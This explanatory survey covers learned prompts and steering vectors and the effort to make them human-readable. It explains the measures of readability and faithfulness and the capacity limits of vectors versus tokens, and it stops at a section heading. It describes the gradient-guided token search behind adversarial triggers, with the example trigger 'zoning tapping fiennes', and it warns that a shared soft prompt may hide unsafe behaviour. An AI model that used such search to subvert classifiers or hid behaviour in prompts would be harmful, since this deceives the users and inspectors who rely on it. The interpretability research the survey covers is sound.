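# Can learned prompts and steering vectors be kept human-readable without losing their power?

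## Learned vectors and token strings that control a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. People usually control one with a prompt, which is an instruction or a few worked examples placed before the input. A computer can also search for whatever makes the model do a task best, but the result need not be readable English. It may be a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any words, or real words in an order nobody would write. Either can beat a hand-written prompt by a wide margin even when its user can't tell what it means. Researchers have spent several years trying to turn these results into readable text, or to keep them readable from the start.

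### From text to numbers

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. An embedding has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,024 in RoBERTa-large, two older models that appear often in this literature.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers along the residual stream, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes as an information highway. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it without erasing what was already there. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and the layers between them process each position separately. An activation is the vector the model has computed at one layer and one position. After the last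 layer, the model converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

A language model uses tokens only at its input and output. In between, it does arithmetic on vectors, and the same arithmetic works on a vector that doesn't correspond to any token.

Ordinary training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define its layers. The training program measures how low a probability the model assigns to the right answer, calculates which way to adjust each weight (the gradient), adjusts them all, and repeats. The same procedure works with a frozen model, a trained model whose weights are kept fixed. The gradient still passes back through the whole network, but the program updates only a small set of added numbers. For the largest version of Google's T5, which has 11 billion weights, five added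 vectors contain 20,480 numbers.

The dataset SST-2 can illustrate each kind of addition. It consists of sentences from film reviews, which the model has to classify as positive or negative. To the sentence "a real joy," someone writing a prompt by hand might add "this movie was" and a blank, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to "fantastic" and "terrible" in the blank. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, tried this with RoBERTa-large and got 85.3% right on the development set, a held-out part of the data.

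### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors placed before the input, in positions normally filled by token embeddings. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) gave the method its usual form. The input's $n$ tokens become a matrix $X_e$ with $n$ rows, the soft prompt is a matrix $P_e$ with $p$ rows of the same width, and the model receives the two stacked together, $[P_e; X_e]$. Training changes only $P_e$, to maximise the probability of the right label, $\Pr(Y \mid [P_e; X_e])$. The vectors can start as random values or as copies of the embeddings of either common words or the label words. Label words worked best in smaller models, but the choice stopped mattering in the largest one, where soft prompts matched fine-tuning (retraining all the weights) on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests.

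In *WARP*, Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021) trained a soft prompt for RoBERTa-large to classify film reviews, together with one learned vector per label to replace words like "fantastic" and "terrible". Accuracy on the development set was 89.8% with no prompt vector, 93.8% with one and 96.0% with twenty, compared with 96.4% from fine-tuning all 355 million weights. Much of the accuracy therefore came from the label vectors, but adding a single prompt vector of 1,024 numbers still raised it by four points, a large gain for so few numbers.

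### Prefixes

A soft prompt enters at the bottom of the network, and the model computes everything above it in the usual way. A prefix goes further. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, put learned vectors at every layer, so that when the model processes "a real joy." its attention finds trained values at each level, as if extra tokens had come before the review. If $h_i$ stands for all the activations at position $i$, then

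$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i,:] & \text{if } i \text{ is in the prefix} \\ \mathrm{LM}(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the top case, the activations are rows of the trained matrix $P_\theta$. In the bottom case, the frozen model computes them from the current token $z_i$ and everything to its left. Li and Liang found that training $P_\theta$ directly was unstable, so they generated it from a smaller matrix using an extra network, which they discarded after training.

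Li and Liang tested prefixes on writing tasks, such as turning a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. On one such dataset, GPT-2 with a prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written answers. Fine-tuning scored 68.2, and learned vectors at the input alone scored at most 62.2. They rank real tokens as the least expressive option, followed by free vectors at the input and then prefixes. The more expressive options are also harder to read, because input vectors at least share a space with the embeddings of real words, while the upper layers of a prefix have no vocabulary to compare them with.

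### Steering vectors

A steering vector is added to the text's activations at a chosen layer rather than placed before the text.

The term "steering vector" originally meant a vector that makes a frozen model write one exact sentence, as Subramani (2026) recounts in *Harnessing the Latent Space*. In the original work, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Subramani and colleagues found a vector for each sentence by using gradient descent to maximise the sentence's probability. They then averaged the vectors of positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for negative ones, and added the difference while the model was reproducing "the desserts were very bland." This had no effect at full strength, but at 1.5 times that strength the model wrote "the desserts were very tasty." Subtracting the difference at that strength from the vector for a positive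 sentence made the model repeat "taste is bitter".

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that requires no training. It runs two short texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through the model, records the activations at one layer, subtracts one set from the other, multiplies the difference by a strength $c$, and adds the result at the same layer while the model reads the user's text. In the film-review test, the model had to continue a review in the opposite mood rather than label it. LLaMA-3 gave 41.7% of negative reviews a positive continuation without steering and 66.9% with it, though the steered text was less fluent and strayed further from the review. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a common later method, which averages the difference over many positive and negative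 examples.

The text used to build a steering vector is often easy to understand, as with "Love" minus "Hate", but the resulting vector may also have effects that the text doesn't suggest.

### Token strings from automatic search

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, found by automatic search, that someone appends to an input to change the model's output. The same kind of search can serve a helpful purpose, in which case the result is called a hard prompt. A hard prompt consists only of real vocabulary tokens, whether or not a person can understand it.

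Gradient descent cannot produce such a string directly, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Shin and colleagues instead put a row of placeholder tokens after the review and searched for replacements. At one position, they computed the gradient of the right label's probability with respect to the token embedding, then took its dot product with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. This gives a quick estimate of which replacements would help most. Because a gradient describes small changes and swapping a token is a big one, they then ran the model on the most promising candidates (10 or 100 of them) and kept the best. They repeated this procedure. For RoBERTa, the search ended with "a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", followed by the blank. That string reached 91.2% on the development set, six points better than "this movie was".

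They adapted the search from an attack in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019), which looked for three words that would make a classifier call positive reviews negative. The search excluded words that express sentiment, such as "amazing", because they would have made the task too easy. It found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when added to the front of each review. The principle is the same as for a suffix, although the words went at the front and the classifier was an LSTM, an older and weaker kind of network than today's language models.

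Anyone can print these strings or type them into a text box. That does nothing to explain why "Clone" helps.

### Why people want to read them

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives two practical reasons to replace learned vectors with text, even when the vectors work. A soft prompt does not transfer between models, because their embeddings have different lengths and arrange meanings differently, whereas a text prompt can be entered into any model. Many models are also available only through interfaces that accept text but not vectors. Turner and colleagues concede that steering has this second limitation too, because it needs access to activations, which providers generally do not give.

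Wen and colleagues also argued that people can mix and match text prompts, whereas soft prompts are too specialised for this, but a later result counts against this argument. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separately trained four soft prompts, for mathematics, code, science and following instructions. Placing the four one after another raised the frozen model's average score over these areas from 50.4 to 67.8. The prompts are still tied to their model, so moving to a new one means training them again.

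The same work makes a third reason, inspection before use, more pressing than it was in 2021. Zhang and colleagues started with models that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics, coding or multi-step computer tasks, and trained soft prompts to give the original versions the same skill. In 22 of 23 settings, a prompt recovered at least 90% of the improvement. Such a prompt for a 20-billion-parameter model consists of 737,280 numbers. People could easily share a file like that, but nobody could tell by looking at it what else it makes the model do. Zhang and colleagues warn that freezing a model does not guarantee that it keeps its safety properties when a prompt is attached.

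The last reason is curiosity about what the training found. A vector that solves a task better than any instruction may encode a procedure that people could learn from. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to write out such procedures, though its descriptions keep only 32% of the vectors' performance on average.

These reasons have different requirements. A prompt can pass through a text interface as long as it consists of tokens, even if they are gibberish. It doesn't have to make sense to work on another model either. The triggers that Wallace and colleagues found often worked on models they had never used in the search. For inspection and learning, the text has to make sense to a person and be true of the vector. A fluent but wrong description is arguably worse for an inspector than gibberish, which at least looks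 suspicious.

### The first attempts at reading

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is nearest-token projection, which replaces each learned vector $e_i$ with the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest to it.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues looked for the words nearest to their learned prompt vectors and found none that were meaningful for the tasks. Their label vectors were slightly easier to interpret. For film reviews, the vector for "negative" was close to "defective" and the one for "positive" was close to "important".

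Lester and colleagues listed the five nearest tokens to each vector in their learned prompts, measuring closeness by the angle between vectors, and found tight clusters of related words. One vector was near *Technology*, *technology* and *technologies*, and another was near *entirely*, *completely* and *totally*. Random vectors showed no such clusters, and they concluded that the prompts were learning "word-like" representations. When a vector had started as the embedding of a label word, that label was often still among its nearest tokens after training. In prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions of which about a fifth concern nature or science, words like *science* and *engineering* appeared often. But the prompts made little sense as sequences, and long ones often had the same nearest word at several positions.

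This is weaker evidence than it first seems, because of where the vectors started. A vector that starts as a copy of "technology" is already close to *technologies* before training, so trained vectors should be compared with their starting vectors. Comparing them with random vectors is too easy a test. Zhang and colleagues made roughly the right comparison in 2026. Across soft prompts for six models, between 84% and 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as the nearest word. But in five of the six models, the vectors had moved far from that token, to a median cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.34, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

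A learned vector can turn far away from its starting word and still be closer to it than to any other word, because directions in high-dimensional space tend to be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. Real embeddings are not random, so this is only a rough guide. When a vector has moved this way, its nearest word only shows where training started.

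This objection doesn't explain everything Lester and colleagues saw. Label words also appeared near vectors that had started from random values, usually near several at once, so training must have moved those vectors toward the words. The vectors can therefore pick up something word-like.

Looking up each vector separately may also be the wrong way to find out what the vectors do. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports on ten vectors that made a small frozen model add or multiply a list of numbers. When asked about the vectors alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew and Greek, but when the numbers were included again, it often described the task correctly.

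The projected text also fails as a replacement for the vectors. Wen and colleagues note that swapping a well-trained soft prompt for its nearest tokens badly damages performance. An even bigger problem is waywardness, a 2022 finding that a soft prompt can solve one task while its nearest tokens form an unrelated text.

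## What readable, powerful and faithful mean, and how each is measured

In a case like waywardness, the tokens nearest to a soft prompt may form a good English sentence that is wrong about what the prompt does. The word "interpretable" is too coarse to describe such a case. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) dealt with the same problem in explanations of language models' decisions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the program's real reasoning.

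### Readable

A vector can lie near a real token without being one, and a string of real tokens may not form a sentence. Being near a real token, being a real token and forming a sentence each have their own measure.

To measure nearness, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, took a target text with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$ and computed the average squared distance between each learned vector $e_i$ and the embedding $E(t_i)$ of the token at the same position:

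$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert e_i - E(t_i)\rVert^2$$

This is convenient in training but hard to judge by eye. Khashabi and colleagues therefore used nearest-token projection and compared the resulting words with the target using F1, a standard measure of word overlap. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the resulting words that occur in the target, with recall $R$, the share of the target's words that occur in the result: $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. If the target has 17 words and one comes out wrong, precision and recall are both 16/17, so F1 is 94%. They write that a score this high generally means one wrong word and almost no difference in meaning. The difference in meaning depends on which word is wrong, though, and losing "not" lowers F1 no more than losing "movie". F1 also ignores word order, and it can be perfect even when the target is a piece of computer code.

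The usual measure of fluency is perplexity. A language model reads the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(t_1,\dots,t_L) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

If every token in a text had a probability of 1/13, the text's perplexity would be 13. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports a perplexity of 13.1 for the phrase *Kubrick, "The Shining*, which turned out to be a good prompt for classifying film reviews. A garbled prompt for the same task, containing the fragments *disgusting* and *Rated jer*, has a perplexity above a million. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so if it assigned every token equal probability, any text would have a perplexity of 50,257. The garbled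 prompt's perplexity is roughly twenty times that or more.

In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a soft prompt scrutable if its nearest tokens form a text that a person can interpret. They measure scrutability by the text's perplexity under GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model. But low perplexity only shows that a text is predictable, and repetitive text is very predictable. When they rewarded low perplexity, they got prompts such as "Site Site Site Manager Manager", and they concluded that perplexity might be a flawed proxy for scrutability.

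Some researchers use the total log-probability of a prompt instead of the average, as Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) did in *BayesPrompt* when searching for questions that lead a model to a given answer. The total falls with every added token, so a long, fluent question can score worse than a short, clumsy one. This complicates comparisons, because their method can change a question's length while the rival methods used ten tokens. They also had a language model grade grammar from 0 (malformed) to 1. Their questions mostly scored above 0.9, while the rival methods, which produced strings like "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel", most often scored between 0.4 and 0.5. Those scores are generous for such strings, so these grades are probably better for ranking methods than for deciding whether a text is readable.

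Another way to measure readability is to ask people, but they don't agree much. In *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), 16 researchers and engineers rated prompts from two automatic methods, giving 0 to 2 points each for readability, how well the prompt specified the task, and how easy it would be to maintain. Average readability was 1.43 for one method and 1.10 for the other. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model rating the prompts was much more consistent from run to run, but its scores correlated only modestly with the human ones (0.36). All these prompts were in ordinary English, and people would presumably agree more about gibberish. But a few ratings per prompt aren't enough to tell which of two English prompts is more readable.

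### Powerful

When a task has right answers, accuracy is the natural measure of power. But dividing a readable version's accuracy by that of the vector it replaces can overstate how much power it keeps, because the ratio also counts answers the model gets right without help. Suppose a model gets 60% of answers right with no prompt, 90% with a soft prompt and 81% with a readable version of that prompt. Dividing 81 by 90 gives 90%, but the same calculation would give 67% for a text that had no effect.

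Retained gain removes the part that the model could do anyway. With $A$ for accuracy,

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{A_{\text{readable}} - A_{\text{no prompt}}}{A_{\text{unconstrained}} - A_{\text{no prompt}}}$$

In the example, the retained gain is $(81-60)/(90-60)$, or 70%. A text that doesn't change accuracy scores 0, and one that lowers it scores below 0. The measure is informative only when the vector helps a lot. If the soft prompt raises accuracy only from 88% to 90%, a one-point error in measuring the readable version's accuracy changes its retained gain by 50 percentage points.

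The share of the gain a readable prompt retains also depends on which unconstrained prompt it is compared with. Without a prompt, the version of GPT-2 that Shi and colleagues used classified 66.5% of film reviews correctly. The garbled prompt raised this to 87.6% and the Kubrick phrase to 87.5%, so the phrase kept over 99% of the gain. But the garbled prompt was also constrained, because it had to consist of real tokens. Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts, which don't have that limit, for the same model and dataset and reached 92.4%. Measured against those, the phrase keeps about 81% of the gain, though this figure is rough because the two groups set up the task differently. Retained gain can exceed 100% when the comparison prompt comes from a weak search. On Amazon product reviews, for example, a fluent prompt beat the garbled one by nearly a percentage point.

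### Faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness concerns how a model reasons, which nobody can observe directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because each test uses a different proxy and the results vary between tasks and models. A readable version of a vector only has to describe correctly what the vector makes the model do, whatever happens inside the model, and behaviour can be tested.

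Even so, a sentence can hardly capture everything that thousands of learned numbers do. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation loses information and must therefore be wrong for some inputs. They recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of looking for a single counterexample to refute it.

Patel and colleagues proposed three such measures of the gap between a soft prompt and the text formed by its nearest tokens. A smaller gap means a more faithful text.

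The distance gap is the average squared distance from each learned vector to the closest token embedding. Measuring it doesn't involve testing the model's behaviour, so the gap can be small even when the nearby text has nothing to do with the prompt's task, as happens with wayward prompts.

For the output gap, the model runs once with the soft prompt and once with the text. If $l_{j}$ and $l'_{j}$ are the two scores, or logits, that it gives token $j$ at one output position, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, the gap at that position is

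$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}(l_{j}-l'_{j})^2$$

and the final figure is an average over positions. This comes closer to behaviour, but it can register a difference where none exists. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, yet produces a gap of 25. Most of the sum also comes from tokens that the model would almost never write.

The performance gap is the difference in task performance, such as accuracy, between the soft prompt and the text. It can be zero even when the two prompts behave quite differently. If two prompts each classify 80% of film reviews correctly but make mistakes on different reviews, they agree on only 60% of the reviews.

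A better comparison uses the probabilities of whole responses. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, who searched for token strings that imitate ordinary prompts, measured similarity by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For an original prompt $p^*$, a replacement $p$ and a response $d$,

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \Pr(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log \Pr(d \mid p^*) - \log \Pr(d \mid p)\big]$$

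They estimated the divergence by having the model write responses to the original prompt, computing each response's log-probability under both prompts, and averaging the differences. The true divergence is 0 only if the two prompts give every response the same probability. The original can also be a soft prompt, because the calculation uses only the probabilities of responses.

One of their examples used the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil." They gave GPT-4 the responses to it and requested a prompt that could have produced them. GPT-4 produced "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which has a divergence of 19.4. The automatic search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which has a divergence of 3.7. If the logarithms are natural, a typical response to the original prompt is about 40 times less probable under the gibberish and about 270 million times less probable under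 GPT-4's question. The second factor is so large because differences add up over a response. Over 100 tokens, a divergence of 19.4 is a factor of only about 1.2 per token.

GPT-4's question gives a person the right general idea, but it is a different request because it mentions a garden and leaves out the number of ways. The gibberish contains "két", which is Hungarian for "two".

Estimates of KL divergence can miss rare behaviours that an inspection needs to catch. Suppose a soft prompt makes the model do something dangerous in one response out of 100. An estimate based on 100 responses, the number Melamed and colleagues used in their search, would include no example of it more than a third of the time. A behaviour that appears only with certain inputs is even harder to catch, because the estimate covers only the inputs that someone thought to test.

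### Reproducing a behaviour and predicting it

Retained gain and KL divergence are both measured by feeding the text to the model, and they show whether the text can replace the vector. Someone deciding whether a vector is safe to use needs a text that lets a person predict what the model will do, and that requires a different test.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes a test called forward simulation, in which people receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output "regardless of the true output". For a soft prompt that classifies film reviews, they would read a description of the prompt and a new review, then guess which label the model will output, even if that label is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that a test based on correct answers measures what people think the model should do. They also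 reject asking people whether an explanation seems faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

Many outputs are easy to guess without any explanation, so the test needs a control. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had language models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then had to predict the answer to a similar question, for example about a patient of a different age, with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues defined a score with the same structure as retained gain:

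$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises the accuracy of the predictions from 80% to 85%, it scores 25%, because it achieves a quarter of the possible improvement. Across 18 models the scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations helped but left most of the mistakes in place. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

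*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations helped both people and language models predict answers, but that the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the original question. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues (2023) let people answer that an explanation gives no basis for a prediction. They score precision (whether the predictions people do make are right) separately from generality (how far an explanation applies beyond the case it came with). A vague description of a steering vector could score well on precision because people would rarely predict anything from it.

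These tests are cheap when language models take the place of people, but they are also easier to pass for the wrong reason. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier got half the test cases wrong, so always naming the correct class would score 50%. On several datasets the models scored above 70% without being given any explanation of the classifier. On one set of short biographies, two methods of explanation led to the same average score of 71.2%, although one associated the class "dentist" with dental words and the other offered only academic words, such as "Professor", that counted against that class. The models were apparently classifying the texts themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

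The same thing would happen with a soft prompt that labels 90% of film reviews correctly. A predictor could ignore the description, label the reviews itself, and predict the prompt's output correctly nearly 90% of the time. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on extra cases where the classifier is wrong. They also tried hiding the class names, but then an "explanation" that only revealed those names beat every real method, so they advise including one like it for comparison.

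### Prompts that work without explaining anything

The two film-review prompts from Shi and colleagues, one fluent and one garbled, are both effective and nearly equal in power. Both consist of real tokens, so all three of Patel and colleagues' gaps are zero and both prompts count as perfectly faithful. In a sense they are, because the text is the prompt and projection changes nothing. But a reader can't tell from either text what the prompt does. Someone who saw only the fluent one, *Kubrick, "The Shining*, would expect the model to continue with something about a horror film and would have no reason to expect a classifier.

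Gibberish prompts can be slightly easier to interpret than they look. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, searched for ten-token strings that make a model write a particular continuation. Four of them then marked the tokens that seemed important. A marked token could typically be swapped for only 2 others without changing the continuation, compared with 15 for an unmarked one. But they could see the continuation while marking, and recognising afterwards which tokens mattered is much easier than predicting what a string will do.

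A fluent prompt can also produce the right output for a reason unrelated to the original prompt. Nando Tezoh and colleagues asked their model who won the 2018 French Grand Prix, and it answered "Sebastian Vettel". Their method then found the prompt "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century", which gets the same answer. Anyone who mistook this for the original question would discover the error only by trying other inputs or looking at more of the model's responses.

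A description can also be correct and still retain almost none of the soft prompt's gain. Suppose a soft prompt makes GPT-2 label each review according to its last sentence. "The model goes by the last sentence" would be a true description, and a person could use it to predict almost every label. But placing those words before a review might do nothing, because GPT-2 was never trained to follow instructions. Low retained gain is therefore weak evidence that a description is false, just as the success of the Kubrick phrase is no evidence that it describes anything.

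## What a vector can do that a string of words cannot

You can turn a hard prompt into a soft prompt by copying the embeddings of its tokens, and the model's output will not change. The best soft prompt of a given length is therefore at least as good as the best hard prompt of that length. Hard prompts found by search usually score lower than soft prompts. This may be because no string of tokens does what the vectors do, or because one exists but nobody can find it, since gradient descent works on vectors and not on tokens. A better search algorithm would help only in the second case.

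### Counting the possible prompts

Picking one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes about 15.6 bits, where a bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Ten tokens carry

$$10 \times \log_2 50{,}257 \approx 156 \text{ bits.}$$

In GPT-2 Large, an embedding has 1,280 numbers. At 16 bits per number, ten learned vectors carry $10 \times 1{,}280 \times 16 = 204{,}800$ bits, about 1,300 times as many as a hard prompt of ten tokens. Even a hard prompt that filled GPT-2's input of 1,024 tokens would carry only about 16,000 bits, fewer than the 20,480 in a single vector.

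These figures are upper limits, because a set of prompts can't produce more different behaviours than it has members and can produce far fewer. Changing the last bit of one number in a vector will almost never change an answer, so enormous numbers of soft prompts do the same thing. Patel and colleagues also note that token embeddings lie sparsely in their space and that the model never sees the points between them during training, so it might use those points poorly. Even 156 bits allows for about $10^{47}$ different strings.

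The count does limit how well a short prompt can fit arbitrary labels, though. Suppose someone labels 1,000 film reviews positive or negative by tossing a coin. There are $2^{1000}$ possible labellings, and ten tokens can select at most $2^{156}$ of them, so for almost every labelling no ten-token prompt gets all the labels right. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version. If prompts must be much shorter than the answer, for any model and question there are long answers that no prompt can make likely, because there are more answers than prompts.

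### One vector as a lookup table

Having more bits is useful only if a model can respond to them. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, show that a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can do so in principle. Imagine a model that receives one token and then writes $N$ more, always choosing the most probable. The first token determines all the rest, so a vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives at most $V$ different texts. Petrov and colleagues designed a transformer in which one free vector can select any of the $V^N$ possible texts. The vector is

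$$s_1 = \left(\frac{Y_1-1}{V}, \dots, \frac{Y_N-1}{V}\right),$$

where $Y_i$ is the number of the token wanted at position $i$. At each step, the network looks up the entry for the current position and converts it back into a token. With ten tokens in the vocabulary and texts five tokens long, a real token can select 10 texts and a vector can select 100,000.

In a second construction, the vector has one entry for each of the $V$ tokens a user might type, and the network looks up the reply in the entry for the token typed. One vector can then specify any of the $V^V$ rules for answering a one-token input, while one real token can specify only $V$.

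Petrov and colleagues chose the weights of these networks by hand, and they acknowledge that trained transformers don't work this way. They also tested a trained model, LLaMA-7B. Its 32,000 tokens, used one at a time as prompts, produced 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without trying to find them all. So a trained model does respond to points between the tokens. Depth may help, because later layers can amplify a small move away from a token, as Khashabi and colleagues argue.

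### How much text fits into one vector

A more direct test is how much text a frozen model can reproduce from one vector. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained a separate vector for each text. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce book passages of up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector, with more than 99% of the tokens right. The model's knowledge of English helps it reproduce these passages, so they also tried sequences of random words, where the limit was 792 tokens.

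To isolate the vector's own contribution, they measured how many fewer bits it takes to encode the text using the model's predictions when the vector is added. The saving was about 4,900 bits for the book passages and 4,500 for random words. A vector for this model has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, so training used around 7% of the vector's capacity. That is still as much information as about 270 freely chosen tokens from Llama's vocabulary can carry, though far below the ceiling of nearly 3,900 tokens.

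The accuracy figure overstates what the model can reproduce on its own, because the model received the correct preceding text at every step. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that the few errors tend to fall on the first two tokens, and an early error ruins everything after it when the model has to continue from its own output. In their repeat of the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy averaged 99.96% with the correct text supplied and 40% without it. Most of the capacity was still real. When they lengthened the target one token at a time and trained until the model reproduced it perfectly, the model produced an average of 1,438 tokens with no errors, even when it continued from its own output.

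But the resulting vectors made bad prompts. Putting one in front of the input made models somewhat worse at multiple-choice questions, even when the original text was also there, and models failed almost completely when they had to write out answers. A vector trained only to reproduce a text evidently can't hold 270 tokens' worth of instructions, even though it can store that much information.

Tarasov and colleagues also trained vectors for the same text from the same starting point, changing only the size of the training steps. The vectors worked equally well but were nearly perpendicular to one another. Vectors with the same function can therefore lie in quite different places, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to read a vector from its position.

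### What a prefix cannot change

A prefix has learned vectors at every layer and so carries even more bits than a soft prompt. Petrov and colleagues show that it is nevertheless limited in how it can affect attention. When the model processes a token, each attention head (one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel) gives every position it can see a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ of the text, then adding a one-vector prefix at position 0 changes it to

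$$A^{\text{pt}}_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - A^{\text{pt}}_{i0}),$$

where $A^{\text{pt}}_{i0}$ is the weight that goes to the prefix. Suppose that in "the desserts were very bland" a head gives "bland" a weight of 0.6 and "desserts" 0.2. If the prefix takes half the attention, these fall to 0.3 and 0.1. "Bland" still gets three times as much as "desserts", whatever numbers the prefix contains.

The head's output changes from $t_i$ to

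$$t^{\text{pt}}_i = A^{\text{pt}}_{i0}\, W_V s_1 + (1 - A^{\text{pt}}_{i0})\, t_i.$$

Here $s_1$ is the prefix vector and $W_V$ is a matrix of frozen weights, so $W_V s_1$ is the same for every input. The text affects only how much of this vector the head mixes in. A one-vector prefix therefore resembles a steering vector whose strength varies by position. A longer prefix can in theory push the output in more directions, but in the prefixes Petrov and colleagues examined, attention was spread over the prefix in nearly the same way for every input.

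They tested this on small transformers that process lists of digits. One had learned to sort ten digits into ascending order and got 91% of the lists right. After all its weights were retrained for descending order, it got 85% right, but with a one-vector prefix instead, it got 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that. Another model had learned four tasks, but nothing in the input indicated which one to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. Adding a prefix for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%.

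Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks could both sort a list and add one to each digit, a combination it had never seen, with 93% accuracy. But no prefix taught it to replace each digit with the number of times it occurred (1% accuracy). In a smaller model, changing the weights slightly taught this task (92%), while a 12-vector prefix with at least as many trained numbers scored 0%.

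The limit on attention applies only within one layer. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) also explains that a prefix at a lower layer changes the activations from which higher layers compute their attention. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes alter attention patterns considerably in real language models, and that longer prefixes alter them more. Some of that change may just be attention going to the prefix itself. Petrov and colleagues concede that they mostly studied toy problems and that large models, which learn far more during training, may be less restricted.

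These limits also apply to real tokens, because a hard prompt is a special case of a prefix. On this account, vectors and words both select and combine skills that the model already has. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible view from probability theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a prompt as evidence about which task the model is facing, and conclude that for some tasks no prompt is enough and the weights must change. If a soft prompt mainly selects a skill, it is at least plausible that a few words could select the same one.

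### Prefixes that begin as words

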